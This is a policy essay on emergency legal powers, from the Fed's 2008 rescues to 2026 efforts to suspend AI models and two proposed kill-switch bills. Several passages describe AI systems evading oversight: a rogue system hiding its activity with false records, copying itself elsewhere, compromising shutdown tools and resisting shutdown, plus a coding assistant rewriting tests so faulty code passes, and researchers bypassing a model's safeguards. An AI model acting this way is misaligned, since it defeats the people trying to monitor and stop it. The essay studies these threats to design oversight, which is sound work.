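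In the records of officials' discussions before the bankruptcy, Ball also found plenty of analysis of how the Fed might help Lehman, but little about its collateral and nothing about legal obstacles. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare. He first gave the legal explanation on 7 October, and later said he regretted not being more straightforward in September. When the commission that investigated the crisis asked him how many dollars of collateral Lehman had lacked, he did not answer. The Fed also refused to let Lehman's London subsidiary borrow from its programme for dealers, but a week later it opened the programme to the London subsidiaries of three competitors. Ball concludes that Paulson, who had no legal power over the Fed's lending, decided against a rescue,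 partly because critics had attacked him over earlier ones. He adds that officials underestimated the damage a bankruptcy would do.

Ball's critics focus on whether Lehman was solvent. He estimates that its net worth was between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* calls this very optimistic, since Lehman had shown its books to possible investors around the world without finding a buyer. It cites an estimate by the economists William Cline and Joseph Gagnon that Lehman's assets fell $100 billion to $200 billion short of its liabilities. A shortfall that large would also undermine Ball's simplest calculation, because the assets would have been worth only $370 billion to $470 billion, against a possible need of $455 billion. In the worst case, the loan would have exceeded its collateral by $85 billion.

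Lehman's failure to find a buyer does not prove that it was insolvent. The British bank Barclays almost bought it on the final weekend, but the deal collapsed because British regulators would not approve it without a shareholder vote. Barclays' interest does not prove that the whole company was solvent either, because other banks were going to finance some of Lehman's worst assets as part of the deal.

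Ball has the better evidence on why officials acted as they did. If they had refused the loan because of a shortage of collateral, somebody would presumably have measured the shortage first, and nobody has produced the calculation. It is less certain that the loan would have been safe. In 2008, section 13(3) required only that the Reserve Bank be satisfied with the security, not that the borrower be solvent. Officials who did not want to lend could easily say they were not satisfied.

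Fed officials were less strict about AIG's collateral. It included shares in AIG's own insurance subsidiaries, which had no market price, and Ball thinks they may have been worth less than the loan. AIG soon needed more money, and Judge reports that the Fed and the Treasury eventually paid out more than $184 billion. The government ultimately made a profit, but later research found that AIG's troubles went beyond a shortage of cash. The Fed may therefore have rescued the kind of company that its officials said they could not legally rescue.

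### The shareholders' lawsuit

In return for the $85 billion, the government took interest, fees and 79.9% of AIG. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued in 2011. It claimed that section 13(3) let the Fed charge interest on a loan but not take ownership of the borrower, and asked for tens of billions of dollars.

In June 2015 the Court of Federal Claims agreed that the Fed had broken the law but awarded the shareholders no damages. The judge reasoned that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would have been worthless, so the government's illegal demand had cost them nothing. Both sides appealed. In May 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the finding of illegality, ruling that Starr had no right to sue because any claim over the new shares belonged to AIG itself, whose board had decided not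 to bring one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

The government therefore won, but the courts never finally decided whether the Fed could take a stake in a borrower. This matters because a lender that cannot take a stake earns only interest on a loan that rescues the borrower's shareholders, and gets no share of the recovery. The lawsuit also shows how little guidance the clause gave officials, who were publicly criticized for obeying a legal limit that may not have existed in Lehman's case and sued for allegedly exceeding one in AIG's.

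### A currency fund guarantees the money markets

The run on money market funds in the week after Lehman's failure raised a different legal problem, because nobody had clear authority to guarantee the funds. The Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created in 1934 to influence the value of the dollar. The Treasury had already stretched that purpose in 1995, when it lent Mexico $12 billion from the fund. In 2008 it offered up to $50 billion from the same source to back a money market fund industry that held more than $3 trillion. The guarantee covered each participating money market fund only up to its value on the day the programme began, so investors had no reason to move new money in for protection.

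The Fed improvised as well. Section 13(3) gave it no power to issue guarantees, so it lent banks the full price of certain short-term debts that they bought from money market funds. If those debts went bad, the Fed could not demand repayment from the banks. Judge describes this as effectively a guarantee. The Fed lost no money on these loans, which grew past $150 billion.

Congress responded within weeks. The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of October 2008 required the Treasury to repay the currency fund for any losses on the guarantee, and banned it from using the fund to guarantee money market funds again. The guarantee worked and cost taxpayers nothing, but lawmakers had not agreed to put the fund at risk.

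The same law shows why officials had preferred to improvise. They had asked Congress for authority to buy bad assets, and on 29 September the House of Representatives voted the bill down. Judge cites the historian Liaquat Ahamed's observation that American share prices fell by only 2.5% in the two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, but by nearly 25% in the two weeks after the House vote. The vote cannot explain the whole fall, because prices kept dropping after the House passed a revised bill four days later. Even so, asking a legislature for new powers during a panic is risky, because if it refuses, everyone learns that help may not come.

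### Congress narrows the power, then pays for its use

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, rewrote section 13(3) and added substantially to it, as the Federal Reserve's published text shows.

| | 1932 | September 2008 | Since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may borrow | Any individual, partnership or corporation | The same | Participants in a programme with "broad-based eligibility" |
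| Who must agree | Five Board members | The same | Five Board members and the Treasury Secretary |
| What the borrower pledges | Short-term business debts | Anything that satisfies the Reserve Bank | The same, but with a value assigned to all collateral and enough of it to protect taxpayers |
| Insolvent borrowers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Reports to Congress | None in the clause | None in the clause | Within 7 days, then every 30 days |

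A programme is not broad-based if its purpose is to help one company avoid bankruptcy or to take assets off that company's books. This rules out a repeat of the loans to AIG and Bear Stearns. In exchange, Congress created a resolution procedure for large financial firms. Because programmes need Treasury approval, the Treasury Secretary has a formal veto, whereas Paulson's influence over the Lehman decision was informal. Congress kept the five-vote rule, although as few as two members can approve some loans when fewer than five are available, according to the Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit*.

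The Act's ban on lending to insolvent borrowers is narrow, because it counts a borrower as insolvent only if it is already in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. Lehman would have passed that test on the Sunday before it filed for bankruptcy, and it could have borrowed through the programme for dealers, which was open to many firms. But the Act also requires the Fed to design its programmes to supply cash to the financial system "and not to aid a failing financial company". A future board could read the definition of insolvency as permitting a loan to a firm in Lehman's position, and the design requirement as forbidding it.

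The Fed's first draft of the detailed rules did little to clear this up, because it defined "broad-based" by repeating the Act. Senators David Vitter, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained that the draft could allow the Fed to rescue individual firms. In a letter to Vitter, the Federal Reserve (2015) described changes to five parts of the draft. The final rule requires at least five eligible borrowers and also counts a firm as insolvent if it has generally failed to pay undisputed debts over the previous 90 days.

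The COVID-19 pandemic tested the narrower power. The Fed could open broad programmes with the Treasury's approval, but it still could not make loans on which it expected to lose money, and many businesses that needed cash were risky borrowers. The CARES Act of March 2020 therefore gave the Treasury up to $454 billion to support the Fed's programmes, which it could use to absorb the first losses. If the Treasury put $10 into a programme that lent $100, for example, the Fed would lose nothing unless losses exceeded $10. The Act gave the Treasury a separate $46 billion for airlines and companies important to national security, so Congress kept the decision to help particular industries.

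The CARES Act explicitly kept section 13(3)'s rules on collateral, solvency and taxpayer protection, but eased some limits around the clause. It suspended the ban on guaranteeing money market funds until the end of 2020, and let the Fed's Board meet with less public notice. The Treasury never used the restored guarantee. Instead, the Fed lent to banks that bought assets from the funds, much as it had in 2008, and the Treasury covered the first losses from the same currency fund that Congress had tried to restrict.

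### Too narrow or too loose

Bernanke, Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed in 2008, complained in *The New York Times* in 2018 that Congress had taken away some of their most powerful tools. According to Judge's survey of the debate, the law professor Hal Scott also wants to expand the Fed's lending powers. Another law professor, Eric Posner, would let central banks put capital directly into failing firms. They fear that the next crisis will centre on one large company outside the banking system, and that officials will again have to choose between letting it fail and stretching the law.

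Vitter and Warren had the opposite worry, that officials would find a way around any rule that left room for judgement. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, takes a middle position. He thinks lending in Bagehot's style still works if central banks state clearly beforehand who can borrow and on what terms. Money and Banking argues that the bigger problem in 2008 was the lack of a safe way to close an insolvent firm like Lehman, so a wider lending power would only have postponed the trouble.

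Experience since 2010 is a partial answer to the first group. The requirement for Treasury approval and the ban on single-company loans did not stop the Fed from lending widely in 2020, or from opening another programme after several banks failed in 2023. However, officials have not since faced the sudden failure of a company like AIG, the case that the 2010 changes affect most. Judge notes that Congress mostly added procedures to the powers it disliked rather than abolishing them. This suggests that lawmakers accepted the need for rescues and mainly objected to having no say in them.

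### What an emergency statute should settle

Improvised measures in September 2008 kept AIG open and stopped the run on money market funds, but they also led to seven years of litigation and a ban on guaranteeing the funds again. Legislators could avoid much of this with AI by settling the difficult legal questions before a crisis. The law should specify whether a company can claim compensation when an official orders it to suspend a model, and which court hears the case. It should also set what the government pays if it takes over a company's chips in an emergency, and which budget the money comes from. The Fed had the authority to lend in 2020 but needed Congress to cover the losses, and a power to reserve compute would be similarly incomplete without money to pay for it.

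A permanent power must also be kept up to date. The Fed still had its emergency clause in 2008 because Glass had removed the two-year limit, but the clause was useful then only because Congress had updated the rule on collateral in 1991. AI changes faster than banking, so a list of covered systems or companies could be out of date within months. Defining them by what they can do, and requiring a yearly review of the definition, would be safer.

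Drafters cannot remove every ambiguity from an emergency clause, and one precise enough to leave no doubt would probably not cover the crisis that comes. But they can make it harder for officials to use ambiguity as an excuse. In 1933 the Federal Reserve Board read one word narrowly because it did not want to lend to outsiders, and in 2008 officials may have read another phrase narrowly for reasons of their own. Since 2010 the Fed has had to explain each emergency loan to Congress within seven days, but the clause does not require it to explain a refusal. An AI statute could require officials to explain both their emergency orders and their refusals. An official who considered an order and decided against it would have to record the reasons at the time, including any legal limit that stood in the way, so that lawmakers could change the limit before the next emergency.

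## Powers governments can already use to stop an AI system

On 12 June 2026, American officials used an export law to take two of the world's most capable AI models off the market. No federal law at the time gave them a power designed for shutting one down. The Treasury had improvised in a similar way in 2008, when it used a currency fund to guarantee money market funds.

### The order of 12 June 2026

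The two models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model and had been released by Anthropic three days earlier. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

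Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which took the form of an "is-informed" letter. Normally the Commerce Department controls an export by publishing a rule that lists the item. With an is-informed letter, officials privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies at once. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

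The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first, a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

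Lutnick therefore required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, but did not order a shutdown. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A company that already verified nationality could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving Americans. A licence requirement also controls only who may use a model, so the developer can keep running it. That would be a serious gap if a developer had lost control of a system, because the danger would then come from the system itself rather than its customers.

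Journalists who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. A Bloomberg report, reposted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions but threatened criminal and civil penalties. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere obtaining the models. Both descriptions can be right, because Lutnick named the risk that the regulation requires but apparently gave no facts to support it.

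Anthropic learned the facts behind the order from conversations with officials. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. An early article by Stanciuc (2026), *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, linked the order to a different bypass, posted on X two days before. The Amazon report is the better supported explanation, because Anthropic and the government's defenders both describe a finding of that kind.

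The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the administration contacted the company on the Friday of the order, and that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Both accounts could be true if the request, the refusal and the order all came on that Friday. In a letter to Lutnick published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked when officials first raised their concerns, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem.

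### Whether using a model is an export

Export law covers things that cross a border or are transferred to a foreigner. The weights of Fable 5 never left Anthropic's servers. Users send questions over the internet and get answers back, so the Commerce Department had to treat this exchange as an export, an approach Mayer Brown calls novel. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had held that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

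*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, compares a hosted model with ordinary software. Under export regulations, showing a foreigner a program's source code, the instructions a programmer writes, can count as an export. Sharing object code, the version a computer runs, does not count in the same way, although a skilled engineer can slowly work back from it to the source. Foreign laboratories can likewise collect a model's answers and use them to train a rival. If the possibility of slow extraction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a model's answers one.

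Rozenshtein was more favourable to the government. He suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build, for example, tools for cyberattacks. However, he wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to produce.

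The order was also much broader than the risk cited to justify it. The regulation concerns military intelligence in listed countries, but Lutnick's licence requirement applied equally to a Canadian software engineer. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, but accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern. The four House members asked whether officials had followed the 2018 Act's consultation and public notice procedures for emerging technologies. At a July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

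On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down (The Next Web, 2026). Legion, which has employees in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded its authority. A week later the government lifted the controls, which removed most of what Legion wanted the judge to stop. Anthropic had complied with the order and negotiated. As with the Federal Reserve's stake in AIG, officials used a doubtful power, the crisis passed, and the next official to consider it will face much the same legal uncertainty.

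### How the models came back

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic's foreign staff regained access too. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its partners.

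Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter for Fable 5. The company reports that the filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes these security commitments as the reason the department dropped the licence requirement. Anthropic presents many of them as an extension of work it was already doing, so it is unclear how much the government demanded and how much the company volunteered. Officials had not published any test that Anthropic had to pass, although the House members had asked for one on 18 June.

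The order affected other companies as well. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI did so, describing it as a short-term step. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, and he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". A single use of export law in 2026 seems to have made a voluntary system much harder to refuse, much as a permission that the Bank of England never used changed how bankers behaved in 1866.

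### Justified, disproportionate or political

Sacks defended the order as a reluctant last resort. According to Rozenshtein's summary, he said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that users could turn Fable 5 into something like a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. There is a reasonable argument for acting first in such a case, because officials can restore a model after three weeks but can't undo an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

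Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The Washington think tank CEPA argued that the order mainly hurt defenders, who lost a tool for finding flaws.

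Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and its tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had reported. Officials may have feared that the same method would also work for more harmful purposes. But in S&P Global's account of the hearing, Kessler referred to the government's assessment without giving its findings. On the public evidence, the order looks disproportionate. The eventual fix was a better filter, and officials could have given Anthropic a short deadline to build one before cutting off every user.

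The evidence of a political motive is weaker. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises the concern that officials could use such tools to discipline companies that displease them. But the original warning reportedly came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, and OpenAI soon faced limits of its own. Officials could have had both motives, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered while the evidence remains secret.

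Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of models by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company wanted a process set out in law, with clear standards and technical evidence. Several bills introduced in 2026 try to provide one.

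### Other American powers

Officials could also turn to several emergency laws, all written for other purposes. The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to authorising a shutdown. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence, and require companies to put defence contracts first. The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act allow directives that forbid a company to use particular facilities or require it to use them for another purpose. On paper, such a directive could stop a data centre from running a certain model. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over contracts they break by obeying, which would reassure a cloud provider told to cut off a customer.

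But Congress wrote the Act to get scarce goods to the people who need them for defence, so it is better suited to obtaining chips for defenders than to stopping a model. An official would have to argue that switching off a model was a way of allocating computing power, and a developer could challenge that in court. The Act also limits the President's control over goods in the civilian market unless they are scarce and essential to defence. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used a different part of the Act to make developers report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress also has to renew most of the Act periodically.

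The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. According to the Harvard essay, the Treasury has already used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. However, Congress has barred using the Act against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. An existing emergency order on communications technology targets imports from foreign adversaries, so it would not easily cover an American company's exports. These powers would not help much if an American developer lost control of its own model in an American data centre, because there may be no foreign transaction to block.

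Communications law contains a more direct power. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close or take over facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States. The government must then pay compensation. The President can close radio stations in a wider range of emergencies, but most data centres depend on cables. Even in a war, lawyers could dispute whether a data centre is a communications facility. The power would more naturally support an order to the network companies that connect the data centre to the internet.

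The Energy Department's emergency orders are mostly designed to keep electricity flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power companies to generate, deliver or exchange electricity during a shortage or similar emergency. Officials used this kind of authority on data centres twice in 2026. During a winter storm, Energy Secretary Chris Wright allowed grid operators in the mid-Atlantic and Texas, and a large utility in the Southeast, to tell data centres to start their backup generators (Fortune, 2026). In July, the department told data centres on the East Coast to do the same during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). These orders took data centres off the grid so that households could have the electricity, but the computers kept running, which an official trying to stop an AI system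 would want to prevent.

Section 215A separately covers attacks on the grid. If the President declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures to protect the power system for up to 15 days at a time. An AI system's attack on power stations might qualify as such an emergency, but a more damaging attack on banks or hospitals probably would not.

A court can act in a wider range of cases. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and anyone who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt. Courts have also approved unusual technical measures. In 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the Justice Department replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and send the malware a command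 to stop. But the government needs a valid legal claim, evidence that will persuade a judge, and a person or company to whom the order can apply. In most cases of this kind, investigators spent much longer preparing than the hearing took. Nobody has yet tried to use a court order to stop an AI system that its operator could not control.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers written for AI models, though not mainly for emergencies. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. A panel of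 independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk.

The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes some uses in employment and education. But the powers over general-purpose models do not depend on those duties.

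This is a firmer legal basis than American export law because a developer knows in advance that the Commission can ask for a recall, on what grounds, and what fine it risks by refusing. The process is probably slower, though, because the Commission may start by talking to the developer, and an order to reduce a serious systemic risk requires an evaluation first. Any fine would also come long after an acute crisis. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million. That should persuade a company that wants to keep doing business in Europe to comply, but it would not stop a system that nobody controls.

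The Commission's power also covers only the European market. It can keep a model away from European customers, but it can't make a data centre in Virginia or Texas switch off a computer. Article 93 doesn't let the Commission keep a model available either. When the American order cut European companies off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the Commission had no power under the Act to restore their access.

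### Six steps from monitoring to the power switch

Legal authority is useful only if somebody can carry out the order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what would happen if American officials tried to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. It describes six increasingly drastic responses and how each could fail.

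| Step | Action | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | The developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
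| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, does not respond or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to cut the connection | Internet carriers, exchanges and shared data centres | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack clear authority |
| 6 | Cut the electricity supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

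OpenAI's trouble in July 2026 ended at the third step, when the company stopped its own tests. The June export order fits none of the steps because it restricted customers and left the model under its developer's control.

Colgan and colleagues focus most on a case of medium severity, in which a company rents space in a shared data centre and runs its own modified version of a model, which the original developer cannot control. The system gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while false records hide the problem from the company that runs it. Officials may know where the machines are, but no developer can simply switch off the software.

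This case was chosen because the law matters most in it. Officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation, but in a less serious one, a utility's lawyers would want to know who had authorised the disconnection and who would pay if it was a mistake.

The white paper lists four reasons why the earlier steps might fail: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the system may have compromised the tools that people would use to stop it, or the people responsible may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that these failures should not be treated as independent, because a capable system working against its operators would try to bring about all four. If they were independent and each had a one in ten chance, all four would happen together in only one in 10,000 incidents. The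 argument is a sound reason not to multiply the odds, but it depends on the system being both hostile and very capable.

Cutting a large site's network access may not be easier than cutting its power, because the site can have many connections. Suppose it has ten, each run by a different company, and each company has a 95% chance of cutting its connection within an hour. If the companies act independently, the chance that all ten connections are down after an hour is about 60%. One missed connection might be enough for the system to keep working. Officials could improve the odds by asking the data centre to disconnect its own equipment, but that would be a return to the fourth step, and the operator may not cooperate.

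### Why cutting the electricity may not work

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's power fast enough, and that doing so would be a weak last resort even if they could. They think the courts are the realistic route when companies do not act voluntarily. But a court order could take long enough for the system to copy itself elsewhere, as Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains.

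A utility could agree to an official's request without waiting for a judge. Its engineers already disconnect customers for safety reasons and unpaid bills. But the utility has a duty to serve its customers, and a shared data centre may run systems for hospitals, banks and shops that have nothing to do with the AI system. If the warning were wrong, all of them might sue. A law protecting utilities from such claims would make a quick disconnection more likely, but it would not solve the engineering problem.

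Data centres are built to survive a power cut. Batteries keep the computers running for the first few minutes while diesel generators start, and many sites store enough fuel for a day or more. The white paper cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Some large AI sites also have their own gas turbines, so cutting the grid connection might make little difference to them. To stop the computers, an official would also have to cut off the fuel or send somebody inside to shut them down.

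The sudden loss of a large customer can also disturb the power system. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) describes an event in Virginia in which more than 3 gigawatts of data centre demand disappeared from the grid, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand almost equal at every moment, so they would need to reduce generation quickly. Disconnecting a whole cluster of data centres without warning could cause serious trouble, though disconnecting a single building is unlikely to.

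The white paper acknowledges its limits. It covers only American domestic law and leaves out international coordination and ways of controlling the model itself. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a dangerous system could run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those that could have created it. Cutting the power would probably fail if the system could restart elsewhere faster than officials could detect it and issue an order. The paper's diagnosis is also based on existing law, a hypothetical case and a few power failures. Nobody has tried to disconnect a real AI system against its operator's wishes, so the delays are uncertain.

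Despite these limits, the analysis suggests that officials should approach the data centre's operator before the utility. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off switch, originally meant for fires, that cuts both grid and backup power. Someone in the building could use it in seconds, while a utility that cut the grid supply might have to wait a day for the generators to run out of fuel. An emergency order would therefore work better if officials already knew who ran each large site, could reach them by phone at night, and had the legal power to give them orders.

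Pulling that switch also shuts down every other customer's machines in the room, can damage data, and erases the computers' short-term memory, which may hold the best evidence of what the system was doing. If there is time, investigators would want the operator to disconnect the affected machines from the network and copy that memory before anyone turns them off.

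## Writing a shutdown power: the bills of 2026 compared

On 23 July 2026, about three weeks after the government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models, members of the House introduced two bills that would create a power designed to shut down an AI model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 (U.S. Congress, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which has three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

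That same week, the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. In *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, from his office, Lieu pointed to the break-in and to the White House's restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also cited a system that had escaped its developer's testing environment, in a release from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan. But the break-in can't have prompted Lieu's bill, because the text on his website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, six days before the security alert that exposed the hack.

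The two bills differ on nearly every point that matters in an emergency. The main difference is the trigger, the event or finding the law requires before officials may act.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | Any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations |
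| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Possible orders | Stop running the model, cut off all users or particular accounts, or shut the system down | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use, wholly or in part |
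| Duration | No end date | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| Review by the department | Company can ask within 48 hours; answer due in 5 days | Company can ask for a hearing within 10 days; decision due in 30 days |
| Review by a court | Company can petition a federal appeals court within 60 days | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
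| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

### Which companies the bills cover

The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that sell access to a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would not cover a company that trained a dangerous model and kept everything in-house. OpenAI and its rivals sell some models while testing others, and the Act does not specify whether it covers a company's unreleased models once the company qualifies through its products.

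The FRONTIER Act has no revenue test for emergency orders, and it explicitly covers models that a developer uses only internally. It measures a model by the number of calculations used to train it, while the Kill Switch Act measures the cost of that computing. The two thresholds can be close together. Suppose a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training with 10^26 calculations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so both bills would cover the model. If the price of computing halved, the same training would cost about $69 million, and only the FRONTIER Act would still cover the model.

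Homeland Security could correct this, because the Kill Switch Act requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to review its threshold at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, but the department may only raise the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build an equally capable model with fewer calculations. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

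Neither bill clearly covers a company that rents space in a shared data centre and loses control of its own modified version of someone else's model, the case Colgan and colleagues thought would depend most on the law. The Kill Switch Act does not apply if the company uses the model only for its own work or earns less than $500 million from it. An order under the FRONTIER Act covers modified versions of a model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. An independent company that had downloaded the weights would be covered only if a court accepted that adjusting a model counts as training it. Drafters could close this gap by letting officials give orders to whoever is running the model and to the data centre that houses it.

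### What has to happen before officials can act

The Kill Switch Act lists four kinds of covered incident, and only one requires harm. In that one, a system does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The others are interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, concealment of the system's capabilities or behavior from a monitoring tool, and a "loss-of-control scenario".

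The definition of loss of control is very broad, covering any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. An AI coding assistant that quietly rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes might qualify, although that would not be a national emergency. The main protection against overuse is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

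The Act is also too narrow in one respect, because it allows an order only after something has gone wrong. Suppose researchers discover that a popular model will give clear instructions for making a dangerous virus. Nobody has been hurt, and the model hasn't resisted its operator, so Homeland Security probably could not issue an order. Yet under the same Act, the department must consider requiring companies to be able to respond to a "credible risk" of an incident, for instance by slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities. Companies might therefore have to build tools for acting early that the government could not order them to use.

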